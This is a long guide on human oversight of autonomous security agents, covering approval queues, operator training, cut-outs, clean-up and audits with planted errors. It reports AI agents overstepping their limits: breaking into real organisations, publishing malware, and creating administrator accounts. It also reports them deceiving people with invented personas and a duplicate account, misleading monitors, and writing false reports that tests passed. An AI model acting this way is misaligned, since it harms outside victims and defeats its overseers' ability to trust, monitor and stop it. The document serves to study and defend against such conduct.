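Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. In two ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

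These are the results for identifying the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers more than tripled if people were forced to think, and overall accuracy did not fall. But these people still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions and did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so a team can choose the one that best suits its work.

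Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. The evidence that they also disliked and distrusted these designs, as writers often claim, is weaker. Average ratings for trust and preference were only slightly lower, and the differences could be due to chance. The clearer finding is that participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less, which is unsurprising because they had noticed more of its mistakes. Operator complaints alone aren't a good reason to abandon a forcing design, but the experiment took only about 15 minutes, and people may be less patient with a delay they face sixty times a shift.

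Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more than others on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient.

Asking for the operator's view first is harder in an approval queue, because the request reveals the agent's view. One solution is to show the log first and ask what is happening on the server, with "attack", "planned work" and "can't tell" as the possible answers. The operator sees the proposed isolation only after answering. If the operator and the agent disagree, the screen can show the evidence that would settle the matter.

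These designs also take time, which is another reason to shorten the queue. A 30-second delay on each of 120 requests would take one hour of the two operators' combined sixteen. In the original queue of 1,200, they had only 48 seconds for each request, and the delay would take more than half of that. Operators may also do other work during a blank delay, so the screen should show the evidence while they wait.

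### When the agent reports on its own work

Operators also learn how far to trust an agent from its reports of what it has done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied such reports in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, using 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. Software had logged the agents' actions, so the researchers could compare each final report with the log.

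On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. A language model given only the report scored about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, at reconstructing the kinds of actions the agent had taken.

Much of this is because the reports are short. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could hardly count as mentioning more than 7 per cent of the actions. A summary should be shorter than the log, and "I edited the twelve configuration files" is useful even though it counts as mentioning only one edit.

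The errors in the reports are more worrying. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the log showed that the agent had searched the test files without running them. Another stated that the agent had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. All 99 came from the claims that simple rules could not match to an action, so the share of all claims with support is probably higher.

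The reports also tended to match the agents' actions when the agents had followed their original plans, but when an agent had departed a long way from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than its actions. An operator who approved the plan may then read a report that seems to confirm that the agent followed it, even though it didn't.

A report that omits many actions isn't a useful warning sign either. The share of actions omitted was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in reports from sessions where a developer later changed the agent's code than in other reports.

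The study covers coding agents, and most of the sessions used Claude Code, so the exact figures may not apply to network defence, but the basic problem does. If an agent misreads a migration as an attack, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. It may then say "ransomware contained" because the agent isolated the server, although nobody established that there was any ransomware. An operator who has read fifty such summaries may think the agent has an excellent record, but most of the evidence for that record comes from the agent itself. Dykstra warns that evidence is weakest when the process that produces or selects it also benefits from the conclusion. He adds that an intruder might influence an AI-written summary by planting text in the material the agent reads.

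This is why most entries in the good request don't come from the agent. Ordinary software can copy the log lines, look up what depends on the server and print the exact command. This evidence is only partly independent, since an intruder may have altered the logs too, but the operator at least doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them.

The same applies after the action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed result to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such link. For example, a report that a server was isolated should link to a test showing that other machines can no longer reach it.

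### Training for judgement

A good approval request is of little use to an operator who can't interpret it. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, written after the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set out what crews would need. The Army's board of inquiry had criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Hawley and colleagues argued that drills suit tasks with fixed steps, such as setting up a launcher. Deciding whether to fire requires understanding the air battle, and a crew can pass every drill without that understanding.

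They wanted operators to develop real expertise, and cited research suggesting that this takes at least 5,000 hours of practice with expert feedback. American Patriot operators could qualify after eight or nine months. Israeli officers needed at least 31 months, including time serving in a unit, to qualify for the equivalent post, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40. The comparison includes no error rates, so it shows that other organisations took similar jobs more seriously, but not that longer training reduced errors.

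Hawley and colleagues also wanted crews to practise on failures they had not been warned about. They thought a scenario lost its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees began to recognise it. They warned against teaching each past failure as a separate fault to memorise, since the next failure will probably be different. A security team could vary the ransomware mix-up by taking the maintenance calendar offline in one exercise, listing the server wrongly in another, and having an intruder imitate a migration in a third. After each exercise, an experienced operator should explain why the trainees' decisions were right or wrong. This is hard to learn on real shifts, where an operator may go for days without seeing an error, or may approve one and never find out.

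Their other main proposal was to be "brutally honest" about reliability. Testers should find the conditions in which the system fails, and operators should learn those conditions and why they cause failures. Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators could always apply this knowledge, and called for more research.

Some of these ideas have experimental support, while others rest mainly on experience:

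| Preparation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation errors | Measured. Skitka's participants followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but missed as many unannounced events. |
| Telling people that they must verify | Measured, with no clear benefit in the same experiment. |
| Telling people how reliable the aid is | Measured. People in Wang's combat task relied on it more appropriately. |
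| Military training in general | Compared but not isolated. West Point cadets followed less wrong advice than the public, perhaps for other reasons. |
| Practice on unannounced failures | Recommended by Hawley and colleagues, who report no measured effect. |
| Thousands of hours of supervised practice | Supported by research on expertise in general. Hawley and colleagues did not test it on Patriot crews. |
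| Learning to do the job by hand first | Raised by Hawley and colleagues as an open question. |

The last three may still be worthwhile, even without a measured effect. Failure practice in particular is cheap to try and easy to justify, because people can hardly learn to recognise errors they never see. But a team shouldn't assume that a course has worked just because operators completed it. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. If that holds for security work, a team with a small budget should probably improve its request form before it buys a course.

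Few security teams can train someone for two and a half years before letting them approve anything. Teams can start with people who already know the network and have them review requests alongside an experienced operator before deciding alone. Knowledge of the network is also more likely to stay useful than knowledge of the agent's typical behavior, since a new model may make different mistakes from the old one.

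### How many requests, and how many people?

How many requests one person can review well in a shift is not well established. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, but the trial doesn't show where a limit should be. The short queue gives each operator 60 requests per eight-hour shift, which take four hours to review carefully. That seems a reasonable starting limit, but the team should lower it if its own tests show the catch rate falling late in the shift.

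The limit should account for the operator's other duties. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a simulation in which one operator controlled four unmanned vehicles and had a workload above the acceptable level for most of the mission. It also cites research in which operators neglected to monitor automated agents when unrelated work peaked. Operators should therefore have no other duties while approving requests.

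Operators can take turns approving requests and doing other work, but a team of two needs a third trained person to do this. If one of the two steps away, the other receives 15 requests an hour at four minutes each, which fills the hour and leaves no time to clear a backlog. Handovers should include planned maintenance and anything odd about the agent that day, or the new operator will lack the knowledge that makes human review useful.

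A person who has never investigated an intrusion has less to compare the agent's claims with, but inexperienced staff are still a tempting choice for approving requests because the job looks like clicking a button. An opinion piece from West Point's Modern War Institute compares using them to relying on a shop cashier who insisted that a paperback cost more than a thousand dollars because the screen showed that price. The cashier's job was only to report the price. The author suggests that inexperienced leaders may likewise defer more to a machine, but he offers no data.

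### Does a second reviewer help?

Adding a second reviewer looks like an easy way to catch more errors. If each person catches 70 per cent independently, and either can stop an action, together they catch

1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent.

But each may check less carefully because the other is there. If this lowers both catch rates to 45 per cent, the pair catches 1 − 0.55², or about 70 per cent, which is no better than one careful person. They may also make the same mistakes if they read the same summary. Skitka's pairs did no measurably better than people working alone. The pair will also refuse more good actions, up to 6 per cent if each person wrongly refuses 3 per cent.

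Double review would also overwhelm the short queue. Fifteen requests an hour, each needing two four-minute reviews, would take both operators' full time, and the backlog would never stabilise. If only the twelve most serious requests in the shift needed a second review, the operators would be busy 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under single review.

For those few requests, the second reviewer should work from different evidence and answer before seeing the first reviewer's decision. One could examine the logs while the other phones the server's owner. This is more promising than a second signature because the pair has two ways to discover a mistake, though Skitka's experiment did not test it.

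### Protecting people who refuse

Operators will learn to avoid whichever kind of mistake their organisation punishes more, even when the request in front of them calls for the opposite decision. Managers should therefore judge a decision by what the operator could have known before the deadline, not by how it turned out.

Hawley and colleagues describe organisations that manage dangerous work unusually well, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines. These organisations study near misses for signs of wider problems and let the people with the most expertise make decisions, regardless of rank. For an approval step, this means a junior operator can refuse an action that a manager wants, and the team examines a mistaken refusal to find out what the request left out. Operators also need a way to answer "not enough evidence" so that they don't have to guess. That answer could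 trigger the smaller alternative in the request.

A refusal also has to last. Suppose the agent submits a wrong action again whenever an operator refuses it, and each new operator has a 70 per cent chance of catching the error. The chance that three operators in a row all refuse is

0.7³ ≈ 34 per cent,

so the error gets through about two times in three. A manager who asks around until somebody agrees has the same effect. A refused action should therefore return to the queue only with new evidence, and the new request should include the earlier refusal and the reason for it.

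## Supervising and stopping actions that do not wait

With the short queue, 1,080 of the invented shift's 1,200 actions run without anyone's consent, and six of them are wrong. People can still limit the harm. Before the shift they can restrict what the agent is able to do, and during it they can watch for departures and stop the agent. Afterwards they can undo its mistakes and review a sample of its actions. But a good agent rarely needs stopping, so its supervisors get almost no practice.

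### The takeover problem

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people run industrial plants, described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including noticing when the automation has failed and taking over. But an operator who no longer runs the plant by hand gradually loses the skill and knows less about what the plant is doing at any moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, which someone taking over from failing automation has no chance to do.

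Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it until it no longer can. A defence agent that blocks every address an intruder tries may make the network appear normal while the intruder looks for another way in.

Later researchers measured the loss of what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions using software that then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had switched from working through the problem to passively watching.

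More reliable automation gives operators less practice at stopping it. Suppose an agent needs stopping twice a year, and five pairs of operators take turns supervising it. Each pair will stop it about once every two and a half years. If the supplier makes the agent ten times more reliable, each pair will stop it about once every 25 years, so most operators will never do it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training.

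People cannot take over all of a fast agent's work. The 1,080 actions come to 135 an hour, and two people can carefully handle 30. Taking over therefore means stopping the agent and doing a few important tasks by hand, which the team should choose in advance.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A security team could pause its agent for 15 minutes on a quiet day and have operators handle the alerts. This would show the team whether the stop control works, though it's unclear how much skill it would preserve.

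### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been targeting real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to break into them, in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

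AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Time | Agents | People and monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned actions begin. | AISI has no monitor designed to watch these runs live. |
| 25–28 July | In the most serious run, an agent offers malicious code to a public software project and invents people to support it. | The project's maintainer refuses the code. Another user warns publicly that it is malware. |
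| Morning of 28 July | An agent sends data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. | AISI's general security monitoring raises an alert. The evaluation team starts reading the agent's activity within minutes. |
| Within an hour of the alert | All the runs end. | AISI has terminated the runs and isolated the machines. |
| The following days | – | AISI reviews all 122 runs. |

AISI stopped the agents quickly once it knew about them, but it took up to three days to find out. The alert also depended partly on luck, because the monitoring flagged unusual traffic rather than the deception. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI concedes that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the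 behaviour sooner. It also concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

In the most serious case, the control that worked was someone else's approval step. A maintainer had to accept the agent's code before it could enter the project. The maintainer was in a much better position than the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's prompt trial, because he or she had a project to protect, did not have to decide at machine speed, and did not depend on the agent for information about the project.

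The maintainer may also have had help from the user who warned that the code was malware. That user had suspected it and opened the code in an isolated environment, which gave better evidence than the agent's description. Even this was risky, because the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer. The agent then denied the accusation and used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code independently, so a reviewer counting supporters would have counted the same agent twice.

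The refusal suggests that a person can still stop a capable agent when the action has to wait and the reviewer has time and independent evidence. But one refusal doesn't establish a catch rate, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic found out

The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month turned out to be OpenAI's. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in a closed environment. They exploited flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software, reached the internet through it, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

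OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about them scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and the agents kept working until the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight on 8 July.

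Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security signals. But its detection had problems too. According to a summary by the Italian technology company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the signals' priority as they should have. The agents spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

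OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned agents inside its own network. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, gained full control of a machine and created an administrator account. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, which is a good reason to test weekend cover separately.

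After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed because it left out some of the transcripts.

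| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Its general security monitoring | Hugging Face, the victim | Its own staff, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time before the organisation knew | Up to three days | 12 days after the agents regained internet access | About three months for the April activity, seven for January's |
| What stopping took | Under an hour from the alert | More than five and a half hours from the 19 July alert to the first stops | It halted all cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs |

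Anthropic's fast halt came too late to affect the runs it had found, so the last row is best read with the one above it. The agents also acted differently in the three cases. Anthropic's reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, AISI's had permission to use the internet, and OpenAI's broke through a barrier. Because of these differences and the small number of incidents, the table is a poor way to rank the three organisations. Still, in all three cases most of the delay came before anyone had decided to stop anything.

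OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty would be a reason to pause. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent

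Supervisors have less to catch if the agent can't leave its permitted area. Anthropic's test prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to check the network configuration before every evaluation and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

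A written instruction is a useful reminder, but an agent can ignore or misread it. If a defence agent must never touch the payroll server, its credentials shouldn't work there. Somebody should try them there to confirm this, since Anthropic and its partner both wrongly believed their connection was closed.

Operators also need to plan for tasks that an agent can't complete. OpenAI's test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a September assessment. An agent told to remove an intruder may likewise find that it can't do so within its limits. It needs a permitted way to report this and stop, and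 the operator should treat the report as useful information, not as a failure.

An agent's own judgement is a weak substitute for such limits. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck.

### Detecting, deciding, stopping and undoing

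The number of actions that run before a faulty agent stops is

actions = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop).

In the invented shift, the actions that don't wait run at 2.25 a minute. Suppose the agent's list of equipment becomes corrupted, and from that moment a fifth of these actions are wrong:

| Stage | Time | Actions during it | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
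| Detect: an operator notices complaints about lost connections | 20 minutes | 45 | 9 |
| Decide: the operators work out that the agent is at fault | 10 minutes | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Stop: they find the right control and pending commands finish | 5 minutes | 11.25 | 2.25 |
| **Total** | **35 minutes** | **about 79** | **about 16** |

A perfect stop button would prevent only the last 11 actions, while a monitor that detected the fault in two minutes would prevent about 40. The team could also save most of the ten minutes of decision time by agreeing beforehand how many complaints are enough to pause the agent.

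At this rate, an agent would take 135 actions in the hour that AISI needed after its alert, and about 750 in the five hours and 34 minutes that OpenAI needed. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute limit, the agent could take about 68 actions before anyone had to pause it. These totals exclude actions taken before the alert.

The invented rate is plausible. noze reports roughly 17,600 actions at Hugging Face over four and a half days, or about 163 an hour, with 7,677 on the busiest day. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but enough succeeded for the operation to spread across several internal systems.

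Undoing wrong actions usually takes longest. After the invented fault, the operators have about 79 actions to check and don't know which 16 are wrong. If each check takes four minutes, two people need more than two and a half hours. They could reverse all 79 at once, but this would also undo about 63 correct actions and might reconnect a real intruder. A better plan is to start by reversing the actions that cut off important services, then check the rest.

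The clean-up is harder if the agent has created anything that remains after it stops. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also started rebuilding the compromised systems. An earlier clean-up had been incomplete, and some of the agents of 19 July used key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. On a smaller scale, AISI found later agents reusing accounts that an earlier one had created.

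A team that stops an agent also needs to revoke its credentials and any it has issued, and to look for scheduled jobs or copies that could restart the work. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the intrusion, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Some effects can't be undone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Removing the package prevented further downloads but did not undo the theft of credentials from one of those systems. Hugging Face likewise had to replace stolen credentials as well as rebuild machines.

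The team can prepare a way to undo each action before a defence agent takes it. The agent's software can save the previous settings, give every temporary block an expiry time, and record the fault or alert that led to each action. The operators can then find and reverse every action that resulted from the corrupted equipment list without reading the whole log.

### Cut-outs that act before anyone answers

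Two minutes is too short for an operator to notice a fault, understand it and respond, but software can stop an agent in that time. An automatic cut-out blocks or pauses the agent when a preset condition occurs, then notifies a person. It must not wait for consent, because that would create another approval queue when the agent needs to be stopped quickly.

After its incidents, Anthropic built a system in which a separate AI model checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the model flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

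A cut-out should assess an agent's actions and give little weight to its stated reasons. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But other monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as a simulation. That reasoning also misled Anthropic's staff at first. In July they wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but in September they said they should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

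These results are encouraging for live monitors but don't show how well they will work against new behaviour, because Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like when it built and tested the monitors. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

The agent must also be unable to reach the cut-out. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A team should run the cut-out on separate machines, with accounts that the agent can't use or change.

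### The harm from a false stop

Pausing a test costs an AI company some research time. Pausing a defence agent can leave an intruder free to spread, so a rule that suits OpenAI's evaluations may be dangerous on a working network. If *p* is the chance that the agent is faulty, stopping it is worthwhile when

*p* × harm per minute from a faulty agent > (1 − *p*) × harm per minute from losing a sound one.

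Suppose a faulty agent does $1,000 of harm a minute. If stopping a sound agent costs $100 a minute on a quiet night, the operators should stop the agent once the chance of a fault exceeds 9 per cent. During an intrusion, stopping a sound agent might cost $5,000 a minute, so they should keep it running until the chance exceeds 83 per cent. In a laboratory test, the cost of stopping a sound agent is close to zero, so even a slight suspicion justifies a stop.

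False stops add up even when rare. Anthropic's automated permission check blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. A cut-out with the same error rate would wrongly fire about four times in the 1,080 actions. If each false stop blocked only one action, the effect on the shift would be slight. If each one paused the whole agent for 20 minutes while an operator investigated, the agent would be paused for 80 minutes, a sixth of the shift. Operators would also get used to restarting the agent without looking into the cause.

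An intruder may try to cause a false stop deliberately, for example by imitating whatever triggers the cut-out. The best protection is probably to stop as little as the situation allows:

| What happens | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to act on a machine outside its limits | Block that action and alert an operator |
| The agent isolates laptops much faster than usual | Hold further isolations, but let it keep blocking outside addresses |
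| The maintenance calendar or equipment list goes offline | Send isolations that depend on it for approval |
| Nobody answers a serious alert within five minutes | Allow only actions that expire by themselves |
| The agent tries to change its own limits, its logs or the cut-out | Suspend all its credentials |

Only the last response removes the agent completely, because an agent that alters its own controls could undo any smaller restriction. Isolated machines should stay isolated when the agent stops, unless an operator releases them. Otherwise the intruder regains them just as the defence disappears. Restarting the agent should require a separate command from opening its queue, and some evidence that the team has fixed the cause. A team can fix one cause and miss another, as OpenAI did before its restart on 7 July.

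### Reviewing what nobody saw

Some errors will cause no complaint and trigger no cut-out, so somebody has to look for them afterwards. Reviewing 30 random actions from the 1,080 takes one operator two hours. On any one shift, the sample has only about a 15 per cent chance of including any of the six wrong actions. Over 20 shifts, the reviews should find three or four wrong actions, enough to estimate the error rate roughly and perhaps reveal a pattern, such as errors during maintenance.

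A small random sample is likely to miss rare, serious events. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July came from six of its 141,006 runs. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of those six runs.

For those events, software has to search everything and people have to read what it flags. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other case as serious. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts from its earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A security team can likewise search its agent's logs for new accounts, connections to unfamiliar addresses, and actions on machines outside the usual set.

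Reviewers can still dismiss a correct flag. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. A security team could also have a second person recheck a few dismissed flags each week without seeing the first person's reasons.

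## Judging whether an approval step is real oversight

An organisation can sort its agent's actions, rewrite the requests and train the operators, and still not know whether the operators' approval makes any difference. The approval log can't show this, because it has a name and a time beside each decision whether or not the operator read the request. An auditor, whether from outside the organisation or from another team, needs other records.

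### Five questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask whether the operator had the time, evidence, competence and authority to refuse an action, and whether the operator's decisions changed what happened. Each question needs its own record:

| Question | Record that would answer it | Result that should worry the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator have time? | When each request arrived, when the operator opened and answered it, and when the action was due | Most answers come within seconds or after the deadline |
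| Did they have evidence? | A saved copy of each request as the operator saw it, and a log of what they opened | Operators approve on the agent's summary alone |
| Were they competent? | Results of exercises on the same kind of action, including failures nobody announced | Operators have certificates but no test results |
| Could they refuse? | Every refusal, what happened to it, and who overruled it | Nobody ever refuses, or managers overrule most refusals |
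| Did it change outcomes? | Results from planted errors, and later checks on a sample of real decisions | Operators refuse wrong actions hardly more often than correct ones |

Timing records can show that an approval step is inadequate more reliably than they can show that it is real oversight. In the original invented shift, operators had 48 seconds for a four-minute review, which was enough for the auditor to conclude that the step failed. But if a request stays open for four minutes, the operator may have reviewed it carefully or may have been away from the desk. Comparing times across different kinds of request can help. An operator who spends nine seconds on a request affecting a laptop and the same time on one affecting the main customer server is probably not checking the server request properly.

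The saved copy of the request matters because logs and equipment lists change. An auditor who checks the current versions may find a migration notice that the operator never saw. Dykstra also proposes that organisations record the assumptions behind a decision and what remains unknown, and keep both up to date. One of his proposed measures is "invalidation latency", roughly how long it takes to notice that an assumption has failed. An auditor could measure this by disconnecting the maintenance calendar during an exercise and timing how long operators keep treating it as complete.

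A lack of competence is easy to overlook in someone who meets the formal requirements. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which ProPublica reported on in 2025. The Pentagon restricted foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft had engineers in China prepare changes to government cloud systems and escorts in the United States enter them. The escorts satisfied the rule about who could touch the system, but they were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, so many could not have recognised a harmful change.

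If operators have never refused a request, the agent may be excellent, or the operators may be afraid to say no. The auditor can look for a case in which an operator refused something a manager wanted, and find out what happened to the request and to the operator. If there is no such case, the auditor can set up an exercise in which a manager who knows about the test presses the operator to approve a wrong action.

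An operator with time, evidence, competence and authority may still read the log and defer to the agent, so the auditor also has to measure outcomes. But good results aren't sufficient by themselves, because they cover only the kinds of error that somebody has tested. Operators who rely on the agent's summary may catch every planted error that the summary reveals but miss real errors that it hides.

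### Planting errors

Airports have used planted errors for years. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener notices, and then displays a notice that it was a test.

The simplest way to test an approval queue is to change only the text of the prompt, as in Anthropic's permission trial. This works if the operator can see the error in the request itself. Many of a defence agent's errors can be seen only elsewhere, such as in the maintenance calendar, so a tester who invents a request may also have to invent the evidence against it. Using a real situation is often easier. If staff are migrating a server tonight, the tester can submit a request to isolate it as a suspected ransomware victim. An operator who checks the calendar or asks the server's owner will then get true information.

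The test software should sit between the approval screen and the network, and block the planted action whatever the operator decides. It should then tell the operator that the request was a test and what was wrong with it. The software's ability to put requests in the queue would be useful to an intruder, so it needs the same protection as the agent's own controls.

Suppose the team plants two errors per shift in the short queue of 120 requests. They add eight minutes of review to the two operators' combined sixteen hours, and after 25 shifts the team has 50 results. If operators caught 35 of the 50, the measured catch rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower:

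| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | about 40% to 89% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | about 56% to 81% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | about 63% to 76% |

A fall from 70 to 62 per cent between one set of 50 planted errors and the next may be chance. The figures are even less reliable for individuals. If ten operators share 50 errors, each sees about five, far too few to rank them or to decide who needs retraining.

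The auditor also needs the false-rejection rate. Somebody has to examine the refused requests afterwards and count those that should have been approved. This is less work than searching the approved requests for errors, because there are fewer refusals.

Planted errors measure what operators catch, but not how much harm the approval step prevents in practice. A team could measure this more directly with a randomised trial in which half the requests wait for approval and half run at once, but only for minor, reversible actions, not ones that could take down the network. Suppose 5 per cent of the proposed actions are wrong. If operators catch 70 per cent of these, only 1.5 per cent of the proposals in the approval group will be wrong and still run. With about 400 requests in each group, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If operators catch only 14 per cent,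 the team would need about 14,000 in each group for the same chance. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore a reason to doubt that the step prevents many wrong actions, though it can't rule out a slight benefit.

### Discernment and caution

An auditor can use two numbers from signal detection theory to tell whether a higher catch rate reflects better judgement or only more refusals. Discrimination (d′) measures how well an operator tells wrong actions from correct ones. Caution (*c*) measures how reluctant the operator is to refuse.

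Both start by converting percentages into *z* scores, which are positions on a bell curve. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion. Then

d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-rejection rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-rejection rate)]

An operator who refuses wrong and correct actions at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many errors they catch. The operator leans towards approving if *c* is positive and towards refusing if it is negative.

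Take an operator who rejects 14 per cent of wrong actions and 3 per cent of correct ones. The first figure is close to the catch rate in Anthropic's trial. The *z* scores are −1.08 and −1.88, so

d′ = −1.08 − (−1.88) = 0.80

*c* = −½ × (−1.08 − 1.88) = 1.48.

The table compares this operator with two others. The last column uses the invented figures for isolating the main customer server: 5 per cent of requests are wrong, approving a wrong one costs $500,000, and refusing a correct one costs $100,000. It excludes the cost of the review.

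| Wrong actions rejected | Correct actions rejected | d′ | *c* | Expected loss per server request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3% | 0.80 | 1.48 | $24,350 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | $36,000 |
| 70% | 3% | 2.41 | 0.68 | $10,350 |

The operator in the second row has five times the catch rate of the one in the first, mainly because they refuse more readily, rather than because they are better at telling correct actions from wrong ones. If the second operator refused less readily, rejecting only 3 per cent of correct actions, their catch rate would fall to about 20 per cent. The second operator is also the most expensive of the three, because refusing 30 per cent of correct isolations leaves so many intruders on the network. Approving every request without reading it would cost $25,000 on average, $11,000 less than this operator's decisions.

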